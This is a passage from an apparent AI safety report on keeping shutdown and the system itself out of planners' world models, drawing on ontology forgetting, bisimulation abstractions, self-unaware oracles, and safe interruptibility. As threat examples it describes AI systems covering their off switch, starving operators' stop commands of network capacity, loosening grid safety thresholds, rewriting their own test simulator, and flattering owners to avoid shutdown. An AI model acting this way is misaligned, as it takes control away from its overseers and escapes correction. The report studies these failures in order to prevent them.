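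An interpolant can also be huge. Konev and colleagues tested their program on SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with about 380,000 concept definitions. They repeatedly chose a random set of terms to keep and had the program forget everything else. It succeeded 93% of the time when they kept 2,000 concepts, but only 59.5% of the time when they kept 5,000. It failed by running out of memory after several hours. In a test that kept 3,000 concepts, the largest result was more than 11 times the size of SNOMED CT. Allowing "or" in the axioms let the program finish all of these cases within 15 minutes, but made it harder to check whether two theories are equivalent. A safety designer would want to forget a few terms and keep nearly all the others, so these success rates are only a rough guide.

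Module extraction selects a subset of the original axioms, called a module, without rewriting them. The module has the same consequences as the whole theory for a chosen set of terms. Its axioms may still contain other terms, so extraction alone does not remove a concept. In the server example, the module for "technician pulls the plug" and "jobs stop" contains both rules, so it still includes the server going off.

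Extraction is more useful for testing whether an omission will make the model less accurate. The designer extracts a module for the terms that the task needs. If no axiom in the module mentions the switch, the designer can discard the axioms about the switch without losing any conclusion about the task. If any axiom in the module does mention it, leaving the switch out may make some predictions wrong.

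Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2013) developed algorithms that extract minimal modules from ontologies whose definitions contain no cycles. Gatens, Konev and Wolter study depleting modules in *Lower and Upper Approximations for Depleting Modules of Description Logic Ontologies*. No algorithm can extract the smallest such module for expressive description logics in general, so programs compute one that may be larger than necessary. An oversized module is the safer error for this test because it can make the task appear to depend on the switch when it doesn't, but it won't hide a real dependence.

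In this literature, replacing one ontology with another counts as safe if the conclusions that matter stay the same (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018, *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*). A planner's designer needs some conclusions to change, and has to decide which true ones to give up.

### Worlds that nobody can write down

Hand-written models also leave out many things unintentionally. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. To state exactly when someone can cross a river in a rowing boat, an author would have to require that the boat has oars, that the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, that the boat doesn't leak, and so on without end. "The power is on" is another such condition, so it isn't unusual for a robot's model to omit it.

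The difficulty comes when a plan fails. If someone switches the warehouse robot off halfway through a delivery and restarts it an hour later, a classical planner can plan again from where the boxes are now, without explaining the interruption. The planner can't extend its own vocabulary, but engineers who want fewer failed deliveries will look for the cause and may add it to the model as a new precondition.

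Ontology authors often get around the qualification problem with a default rule, such as "driving gets the robot to its destination unless something prevents it". The rule needs a general term for obstacles, and that term includes switches and operators. This is harmless if nothing in the model can affect whether an obstacle occurs. If the author adds an action that makes obstacles less likely, such as locking a door, the planner has an incentive to use it against operators too.

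The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes a broader objection in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that because the world is endlessly complex, AI researchers should stop building their own ideas about it into their systems and should build only general methods that can discover that complexity. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, quotes this argument against fixed lists of the kinds of entities in the world. The programme aims instead for a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people and AI systems can write many different models. Differential equations are one of Dalrymple's examples.

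A meta-ontology has no closed vocabulary. Differential equations can describe an epidemic or the voltage in a server's power supply, so the framework itself excludes nothing. Each model written in it needs its own check for the concepts that should be absent, and another check when someone connects it to a different model. For example, a model of a data centre's workload might contain no term for power until someone connects it to a model of the electricity grid.

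Sutton's argument is strongest for tasks whose world nobody can list. No one has come close to describing by hand the world of a general assistant that answers email, writes software and books travel. The argument is weak for chess, where AlphaZero excelled with hand-written rules, and for the two-box warehouse. Using a closed vocabulary to leave things out is therefore easiest in narrow systems, which are also the least able to resist shutdown.

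### World models written by language models

Language models can produce readable models with less human labour. For example, they write Murphy's code world models (2025), the Python game models that a search algorithm plans with. The 2026 work on distilling this ability trains smaller language models to write them. Dalrymple has more ambitious subjects in mind, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. AI "copilots" would help human experts write these models, and teams of people would audit them.

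The search algorithm uses only the program, so the planner can lack everything the designer wanted to leave out even though the language model that wrote the program has learned about it. The language model's extra knowledge matters little for a board game, because the rules determine almost everything the program should contain. A request to model a warehouse leaves many gaps, which the language model fills from what it learned in training. It might add a battery level, an emergency stop or a supervisor, since real warehouses have them. An inspector can find and delete such additions if they are named accurately.

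Others are harder to see. The program might contain a predicate called "blocked" that a reader would take to mean a shelf is in the way, but that also becomes true whenever a person is present. It might also give one aisle a higher failure rate than another. The difference could come from a narrow turn or from workers who tend to press the stop button there, and a reader can't tell which from the code.

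A closed vocabulary is easier to enforce in PDDL than in Python. Every predicate in a PDDL file must be declared, so a person can write the list of permitted predicates, let the language model define only the actions, and have a simple program reject any action that uses a term outside the list. Python has no such restriction, and a Python program can load a library that reports the computer's battery level or uptime. The designer therefore has to block those libraries and run the program without access to the machine's files, clock and network.

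The omission is hardest to maintain when the designer repairs the program. Suppose the warehouse program predicts that a delivery will succeed, but someone switches the robot off and the delivery fails. If the designer asks the language model to correct the program to fit the record, the most accurate correction is to add a variable for whether the robot is on and the events that change it. The filter on predicates would reject that variable, but the language model could then propose a rule in permitted terms, such as a higher failure rate whenever the door at B is open. To keep the omission, the designer has to refuse this correction too and accept a program that still predicts success.

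## Which variables a learned abstraction keeps and drops

When a planner learns its world model from camera images or operating records, training determines which variables the model keeps, and no one lists them in advance. A network with limited capacity has to discard much of the information in that data. Whether it discards information about the off switch depends on what the training method treats as irrelevant.

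Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has a theory of what a planner can safely ignore. A state abstraction is a function that assigns each detailed state to a coarser one, and the planner cannot distinguish detailed states that share a coarse state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five kinds, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates what each kind preserves. The table also shows whether each kind would let a machine's "on" and "off" states merge if the machine can earn reward only while it is on. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

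| What two states must share before they merge | Can "on" and "off" merge? |
|---|---|
| The reward for every action, and the chances of reaching each coarse state next | No |
| The long-run reward of every action, under every policy | No |
| The long-run reward of every action, if the best policy follows | No |
| The best action and its long-run reward | No |
| The best action only | Yes, because all actions are equally useless when the machine is off |

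Only the kind of abstraction in the last row can drop the switch. Walsh and colleagues report that it is also the only kind for which an optimal plan in the coarse model is not guaranteed to be optimal in the detailed world. Even this kind does not always drop the switch. If a robot can cover its switch, the best action may be to cover it while it is exposed and to get on with the job afterwards, in which case the abstraction keeps those two states separate.

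The same paper describes a procedure for carrying an abstraction over from practice tasks to a new task. The procedure retains a variable if any practice task requires it. It would therefore retain the switch if shutdown reduced reward in even one practice task.

### Distances between states

Researchers call the kind of abstraction in the first row bisimulation, or "model-irrelevance abstraction" (*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, 2022). Its definition is recursive. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Their rewards therefore match however far ahead the planner looks.

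In a world of continuous quantities, hardly any two states match exactly. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a fixed policy, one common form is:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = |*r*(*s*) − *r*(*t*)| + *γW*(*d*)(*P*<sub>*s*</sub>, *P*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *s* and *t* are two states, *d*(*s*, *t*) is the distance between them, and *r*(*s*) and *r*(*t*) are their rewards. The discount factor *γ*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one. *P*<sub>*s*</sub> and *P*<sub>*t*</sub> are the probabilities of the states that follow *s* and *t*. *W*(*d*) is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance *d* it moves. Since *d* appears on both sides of the equation, one has to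 solve for it.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9. Two states that differ only in the colour of a wall earn the same reward, and the states that follow them also differ only in that colour. So *d* = 0 + 0.9*d*, which gives *d* = 0, and the abstraction merges the two states.

In another example, an "on" state earns 1 per step forever and an "off" state earns 0 forever. Their rewards differ by 1 and each state leads only to itself, so *d* = 1 + 0.9*d*, which gives *d* = 10. Their total discounted rewards also differ by 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An abstraction designed to preserve reward will keep these states separate.

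It will keep the switch's cover too. Suppose the machine earns 1 per step while it is on and, as in the warehouse example, there is a 5% chance at each step that someone turns it off, this time for good, unless the switch is covered. The immediate rewards are equal with the switch exposed or covered, so only the future separates the two states:

*d* = 0.9 × (0.95*d* + 0.05 × 10)

The solution is about 3.1, the reward a planner would expect to gain from covering the switch. The abstraction drops the wall colour but keeps the fact that gives the planner a reason to interfere.

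If shutdown never affects reward in the training data, because nobody presses the switch or because engineers delete the interrupted runs, the covered and exposed states look identical and do merge. Work on safe interruptibility, which tries to stop a system from learning to avoid interruptions, has a similar aim. Rare presses may have the same effect. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies abstractions that merge states that are similar but not identical. If someone presses the exposed switch on one step in a thousand, the distance between exposed and covered falls to about 0.09, and a planner that merges states closer than 0.1 will ignore the cover. But if operators start pressing the switch on 5% of steps and the system learns from the new data, the distance goes back up to 3.1 and the planner will again distinguish the two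 states.

### Learning an abstraction from images

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this metric into a training method, Deep Bisimulation for Control. The method trains an encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between two images' lists matches the difference in reward plus *γ* times the distance between the predicted next lists. Unlike many earlier methods, this one does not train the encoder to reproduce the whole image, which would force it to record clouds and buildings.

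The researchers tested Deep Bisimulation on simulated robots with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When ordinary video played behind the robot, Deep Bisimulation did substantially better than the other methods. In a highway driving simulation that rewarded progress and penalised collisions and steering, it drove 179 metres on average but crashed harder than DeepMDP, an earlier method that also learns a compact model. DeepMDP averaged 107 metres, and a system that learned directly from pixels averaged 123.

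A map of the driving encoder's output shows that it gave similar codes to a dark wall, a bright car and a truck on the right-hand side, since each is an obstacle in the same place. Images from a car that had tipped onto its left side also had codes similar to one another, even though the setting sun gave the walls different colours. The encoder dropped the wall colour and kept the fact that the car was stuck, as the distances above would predict. An overturned car is the closest thing in the experiment to a machine that is off, because nothing it does earns any more reward. The merged obstacles suggest how a model could have no category for operators and still record where they are standing.

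Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation encoder retains exactly the causal ancestors of reward, the variables that affect present or future reward directly or through other variables. This explains why an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running. They expect it to fail for picking up objects, because a walking robot can ignore objects. Electrical power is a causal ancestor of any reward that a machine can earn only while it has power, so the encoder would retain power in all of these tasks if it varied in the training data.

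*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) divides the learned state into one part that fully determines the reward and another that contains no information about it. Training penalizes reward information in the second part. The state of the off switch is informative about reward, so this method would also keep it.

### Value equivalence

A model can be much less complete than this and still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that many planners repeat, the Bellman update. It takes a policy *π* and a function *v* that estimates how good each state is, and computes

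*T*<sub>*π*</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S*′)]

where E means the expected value, *A* is the action that the policy picks and *S*′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. They may disagree about everything else.

A value-equivalent model can leave out less when it has to match the updates for more policies and functions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound which implies that matching the updates for 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions leaves at most 200 of those numbers undetermined. With the same 4 policies and 10 independent functions, none are undetermined and the model must be exact. This is consistent with the theorems on general agents described earlier, since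 an agent that has to pursue many goals can leave little out of its model.

Grimm and colleagues report benefits over models trained to predict every transition, and argue that their value equivalence principle underlies MuZero's success. The follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But the true model is value equivalent to itself for any set of policies and functions, so if a network is large enough to represent everything, training it for value equivalence doesn't push it to remove the off switch. Because the method allows omissions but doesn't enforce them, a designer can't infer from the training objective that a particular concept is missing.

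### Sorting variables by control

Some methods take into account both whether the agent can control a piece of information and whether it is related to reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes one from 2022, Denoised MDPs, which uses these two criteria to sort information into four types. It treats as useful only information that is both controllable and related to reward.

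In a test adapted from that work, a simulated robot has to push a button to turn a television green, and its reward depends on how green the screen is. According to the same 2024 comparison, performance with distractions was moderate and varied a lot. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the simulated robot tests were easy for Denoised MDPs and similar methods, because the same background video played in every training episode. Its own tests used a randomly chosen video for each episode and unseen videos for evaluation.

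This sorting could drop an off switch that lowers the agent's reward, which the reward-based methods above would keep. If the switch is in a locked room and nothing the robot does affects it, the method discards it as related to reward but uncontrollable. But if the robot can reach the switch, or block the corridor that leads to it, the switch becomes controllable and stays in the model. The method therefore removes the switch only from planners that couldn't interfere with it anyway.

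Several newer methods look for controllable variables without using reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) groups states by what the agent can control in them over time. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. Its introductory example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Flipping only the power switch reveals "on or off" as a separate variable. A robot that could reach its own power switch might isolate its own on/off state in the same way, if it were restarted afterwards and its records included the interruption.

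The latest work applies these ideas to joint-embedding predictive models, which predict a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to such a model to suppress irrelevant visual features. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains without reward data and assumes that the state *s* has a controllable part *s*<sup>c</sup> and an uncontrollable part *s*<sup>u</sup>, which change independently:

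*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *T*<sub>c</sub>(*s*<sup>c</sup>′ | *s*<sup>c</sup>, *a*) × *T*<sub>u</sub>(*s*<sup>u</sup>′ | *s*<sup>u</sup>)

The planner chooses actions using only the controllable part of the model. The model assumes that this part's next state depends only on its current state and the action. An off switch placed in the uncontrollable part violates that assumption. When the power is off, a command to raise a robot's arm has no effect, so the arm's next position depends on the switch as well as on the arm and the command. A model that accurately fits records of shutdowns must either put the power state in the controllable part or break the independence assumption.

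### Measuring the error

An abstraction that leaves out shutdown makes some wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues bound the effect of such errors by proving that merging states within a distance *ε* of each other changes the best achievable long-run reward by at most 2*ε*/((1 − *γ*)(1 − *c*)). The distance is measured with a rescaled metric that gives weight 1 − *c* to the difference in reward and weight *c* to the future. In the example with one press per thousand steps, setting *c* to 0.9 gives a rescaled distance of about 0.009 and a bound of about 1.8. The actual difference in long-run reward between the two states is only 0.09.

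Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static, because they assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the system has already explored every state. He imagines a warehouse robot, trained mostly in the main corridor, that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes certificates that the system updates as it collects data, so that a verifier can mark such a route as uncertified.

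This would be useful for collisions but awkward for an intended omission. If the verifier finds that predictions fail whenever someone presses the switch, it could trigger more data collection or a refinement of the model, both of which Delgrange recommends for unreliable regions. Either step could bring shutdown back into the model. A designer who wants both certificates and omissions would have to exempt errors caused by shutdown, and the verifier would then need its own way to recognise shutdown. (A sound abstraction, which must allow for everything the real system can do, sets a stricter standard than a small average error.)

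### How a plan can use up what its model leaves out

Omitting a variable from the world model, even perfectly, affects only the planner's predictions. The robot still acts in the full world, where its tasks compete with other things for space, power and time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this competition when an objective leaves out some of the things people value.

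In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. A robot has a fixed objective that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. A shared constraint limits the total, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot improves the world step by step according to its objective and eventually gets as close as possible to the best achievable score.

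The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. The score would rise, so the process could not have settled.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can go below 0. Total utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources, all four may reach 5, for a total of 20. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement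 are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, and the total falls to 14.1. The objective's score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The paper notes that settling at the minimum need not be a disaster, and its second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Optimising any such incomplete objective then eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level.

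These theorems concern things missing from the objective, while the proposals in this report remove things from the world model. Removing something from the model also removes it from the objective, since a planner can score only the outcomes its model represents. This may weaken the effect, because a planner with a coarse model may never discover the best trade-offs. But it can often find them without representing what it sacrifices. Suppose a planner controls how much of a data centre's network its jobs use, and the operators' monitoring data and stop commands travel on whatever capacity is left. The model includes jobs and network capacity but no operators. More capacity means more completed jobs, so the planner takes all of it, and stop commands arrive late or not at all.

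This is a problem for the fourth premise in the case for omission, that systematic resistance to shutdown needs plans picked because they resist it. The planner above cuts off its operators every time the network is busy, without ever looking for a way to do so. The omission still helps if the operators install a separate line for stop commands, because the planner has no reason to seek it out and disable it. The theorem's condition on minimums also supports this remedy, since reserving capacity that the planner can't use keeps the omitted attribute from falling too far. Omitting hardware is less of a worry. A planner that ignores heat and wear may ruin its own servers, which is expensive but doesn't make the planner harder to switch off.

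Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, which prevents this kind of damage. But a planner cannot deliberately hold constant something it doesn't represent, so other equipment would have to do it. The other is for a person to check on the robot at regular intervals and give it a new objective or an OFF signal. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough and receives well-chosen objectives. They stress that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to intervene. In the data centre, the omitted network traffic includes the OFF signal, so this remedy also needs the reserved line.

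In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion without assuming a shared resource. They study agents that know their environment and maximise a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, making the objective safe would take a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. One condition is that how people rate one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about how they rate the others. Marklund and colleagues admit that this is unlikely to hold exactly.

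They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than an uninformed one, which gives some support to leaving things out of the world model. They interpret two common limits, stopping training early and keeping a system close to its starting behaviour, as restricting what the agent learns about its environment. Leaving out shutdown also restricts what the agent learns, but it does so by removing one chosen subject, and the theorem doesn't show that removing that subject is the right restriction.

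In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective penalises outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and risks a catastrophic blackout. They argue that designers can usually rule out a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Leaving the thresholds out of the agent's world model might prevent this plan, for example, but the agent also rewrites the simulator that tests its code, and a designer who had thought only of thresholds would have left the simulator in the model.

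## Keeping a system from modelling itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes proposed a system that may model everything in the world, including computers, operators and power cuts, except the fact that one of those computers is running it. This is an alternative to removing thresholds, simulators and off switches from the world model one at a time.

### The self-unaware oracle

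An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting missing pieces of recorded data, such as text and video from the internet. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it could learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, and perhaps predict when the project's money will run out. But it would not connect the project with its own computation, because its model has no entry for "me". Byrnes thinks nobody can derive a first-person perspective from third-person facts, just as Hume claimed that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

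A system that doesn't model itself doesn't treat a question as addressed to it, so an ordinary program has to search its model from outside. In Byrnes's example, the program looks for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and writes it to disk. The scenario might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people can then try that combination.

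In the discussion below the post, Byrnes explains that to steer the world through its answers, an oracle has to know about both its own internal acts, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and their effects, such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour. If it lacks either kind of knowledge, it can't connect its decisions to outcomes.

Hiding the effects would mean removing from the data everything the oracle has influenced. One commenter, who had worked for a seller of advertising data, doubted that anyone could do this. The company had anonymised its customer data to the legal standard, then found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to three people on average. Byrnes agreed that removing the effects looks very difficult, so he wants to hide the internal acts instead, which he regards as a problem of hardware and software security.

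A planner compares forecasts *p*(*X* | *a*) of an outcome *X* for each of its own possible actions *a*. The oracle's model can contain any outcome and any action that a person or company might take, but no *a* stands for the oracle's own output. The oracle therefore has no forecasts of what its answers would do, and cannot choose between answers by comparing their effects.

The same feature limits the proposal to systems that answer questions. Byrnes concedes that it looks incompatible with reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns from rewards represents its own actions. He adds that a self-unaware system would start modelling itself as soon as it acted in the world. A planner built on top of the oracle would need a variable for its own actions, which would restore what Byrnes took out. Another commenter predicted that someone would build such a planner soon after the oracle existed,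 because agents are useful.

### Building the separation

One critic in the discussion agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said nobody knows how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better by accounting for its own effects, so training for accuracy may favour a self-model. The critic also saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would have one.

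Byrnes gave the example of an idealised computer that searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts the internet. The search procedure has no self-model, but he later added a correction that the program it finds might have one. He also withdrew his claim that any deterministic computation without further inputs is self-unaware. The remaining hope is that engineers could label some variables "world model" and others "self-knowledge", and then prove that no information passes between them.

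He himself names race conditions as a possible leak. In a race condition, a program's result depends on which of two processes finishes first, so the result carries information about the hardware. A proof about the code could rule out leaks of this kind, but it would establish little about what a network infers from its training data, which describe computers, predictors and the people who build them.

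An oracle can also learn about itself more directly, from news reports. If it finds a cure for cancer and keeps reading the internet, it will read about its success and build a third-person model of itself. If it is then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists in Mexico who consult their oracle and learn of a treatment. It has to predict what the oracle in Mexico would tell them to complete that scenario. An exact prediction would require it to simulate itself simulating itself, without end, so it has to approximate.

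Byrnes worries that the approximation might wrongly depict a manipulative oracle, which would make the real answer manipulative too. He considers this error extremely unlikely, but suggests asking for a cure found by people with no access to AI oracles.

### Why training data leave the question open

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) describes a problem that can arise without any such error. Suppose investors trust an oracle's stock market forecasts. They buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast comes true once they act on it. A forecast with this property is called a fixed point.

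They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. Byrnes's oracle would qualify, even with an accurate model of the computer it runs on. But it might still model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on until the calculation settles on a fixed point. Nobody could predict whether the oracle would then announce a rise or a fall, but it would be safer than one that chooses between them on purpose, because it would have no goal that favours either.

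Ordinary training does not determine whether an oracle is consequence-blind. Suppose it learns from decades of market prices recorded before it existed. At least three kinds of predictor fit those records equally well:

- One forecasts what will really happen, including the effects of its own forecast.
- Another forecasts what would happen if it made no forecast.
- A third forecasts a world in which some oracle makes a forecast, without treating that oracle as itself.

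No training example contains an effect of the oracle's answer, so all three can make the same predictions and get the same score. Their predictions diverge only when people start reading the answers.

The training data don't determine how an oracle chooses between predictions that would each make themselves true. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, announcing an 80% chance of event A makes the chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. If the oracle is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens, its average penalty is about 0.50 for announcing 80% and 0.61 for announcing 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score therefore announces 80%, while one that simply reports its estimates has no preference between the two. Both kinds of oracle behave identically on the training data. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting is somewhat more likely to emerge,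 because it takes less computation.

Changing how an oracle is trained can help. Stuart Armstrong earlier proposed that operators hide a small random share of the oracle's answers until the outcomes are known, and train it only on those. This rewards the oracle for predicting as if nobody will see its answer. But operators who want a hidden answer may ask the question again in other words, and the outcome then reflects an answer the oracle could have predicted. The same problem can arise with two companies' oracles, since each can predict the other's public forecast.

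An oracle trained this way may still represent its own existence. Rubi and Johannes say that removing this knowledge would be safer but harder. Developers would need either tools that can find the self-model inside the network or a training set so censored that the system could not infer its own existence, even from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". They conclude that a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make training favour one.

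### A boundary that exists only in the model

Another objection to Byrnes is that no real boundary separates a computation from the world around it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a few buttons, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, and she is too small to hold a complete model of it. Any AI system running on a real computer is in Emmy's position.

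The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards, and none of these programs has to contain the machinery that computes AIXI's actions. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as treating the world as if it had a slot that the agent fits into.

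The anvil problem follows from that slot. AIXI is not computable, but suppose a computer running an approximation of it controls a robot arm that can reach an anvil. The approximation may correctly predict that a falling anvil would crush the computer's casing. But every environment it considers keeps accepting actions and returning rewards afterwards, and it has no experience of being destroyed to learn from. It might therefore drop the anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

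Because AIXI lacks a self-model, it wouldn't guard itself against a permanent shutdown, which is the aim of omission, but it wouldn't protect its hardware from its own actions either. It could still learn to avoid temporary interruptions. If someone halts its arm for an hour, it still receives observations and its rewards drop, so it can learn which events come before such halts and avoid them.

A commenter objected to Byrnes's oracle, citing embedded agency and the anvil problem. Byrnes replied that a program's steps have physical effects, but these effects have little to do with what the steps mean inside the program. Physically, a brilliant chess move is just another pattern of switching transistors. A search that considers only the chess position could produce a physically dangerous pattern by chance, but it would not search for one.

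### The evolved radio

Byrnes's reply covers searches inside a model. But a system can also come to exploit its surroundings because people or programs keep the versions that do well in the real world. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a case of this.

Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates at 25 kilohertz, built from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer program generated designs, and a board of programmable switches turned each one into a physical circuit. Instruments measured each circuit's output, and the program bred new designs from those that performed best. Oscillation was so unlikely to appear by chance that Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

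Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They appear to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers that stayed steady enough for the two milliseconds each measurement took. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Other circuits depended on the oscilloscope that measured them, or stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These circuits had no world model, and the program that bred them contained no representation of radio, only a score that depended on what physically happened. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the same result, since it contains only the interactions its author wrote in. A closed vocabulary gives the same guarantee for a classical planner.

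How developers score an oracle therefore matters as well as what it represents. If they publish its forecasts and then score them against later events, training can favour forecasts that help bring about what they predict, even if the oracle has no concept of itself. Scoring predictions against a fixed archive avoids this, because influencing the world cannot improve the score.

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter pointed to evolution, which preserves and spreads living things without any self-model. Byrnes answered that bacteria can repeat a helpful accident because DNA records it, while his oracle would protect itself no more often than chance. Another commenter replied that selection can happen through survival. Suppose, for example, that 100 companies each run an oracle, and 10 of the oracles happen to flatter their owners. Each year, the owners shut down 10% of the flattering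 oracles and 30% of the rest. The flattering share of the surviving oracles rises from 10% to about 28% after five years and 58% after ten, even though none of them represents shutdown.

This is the exception to the fourth premise of the case for omission, that systematic resistance requires plans chosen to produce it. Leaving a concept out of the world model does not prevent this process, but developers can weaken it by controlling how they test and replace systems, because it requires variation, many rounds of selection and a score that depends on survival.

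### Teaching a system to disregard interruptions

Because a self-model is hard to remove, some researchers leave the concept in place and try to stop it from influencing the system's choices. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

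They point out that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can also cause a bias. In this example, the robot would learn only from dry trips and might conclude that it never rains. They instead keep the data and treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, an overriding rule picks the robot's actions for a while. In the long run, a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no such override will happen again.

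Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Both of the following methods keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) that estimates the long-run reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and *γ* is the discount factor:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which assumes that the best action comes next
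- Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually comes next, even if an operator imposed it

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with a small example, retold here as a choice between two jobs. A sheltered job pays 0.9 per step. An exposed job pays 1 per step, but after the first step an operator may halt the robot, which then earns nothing for that step and returns to where it started. With *γ* = 0.5 and no interruptions, the exposed job is worth 2 in total and the sheltered job 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the exposed job is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns this and chooses the sheltered job, where the operator can't interrupt the robot. Q-learning still values the exposed job at 2 and keeps choosing it, so people can still stop the robot. Sarsa becomes safe too if its target uses an action that the robot would have chosen itself.

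The proofs assume a finite set of states that the agent can explore again and again, so a press of the button can't always take effect at first, although the probability that it does may approach 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action, can have the property.

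An agent that disregards interruptions can't prepare for them, and any design that hides shutdown from a planner has this drawback. If its operators switch it off every night at two, they will want it to put down anything heavy beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Cutting an arrow in a causal diagram

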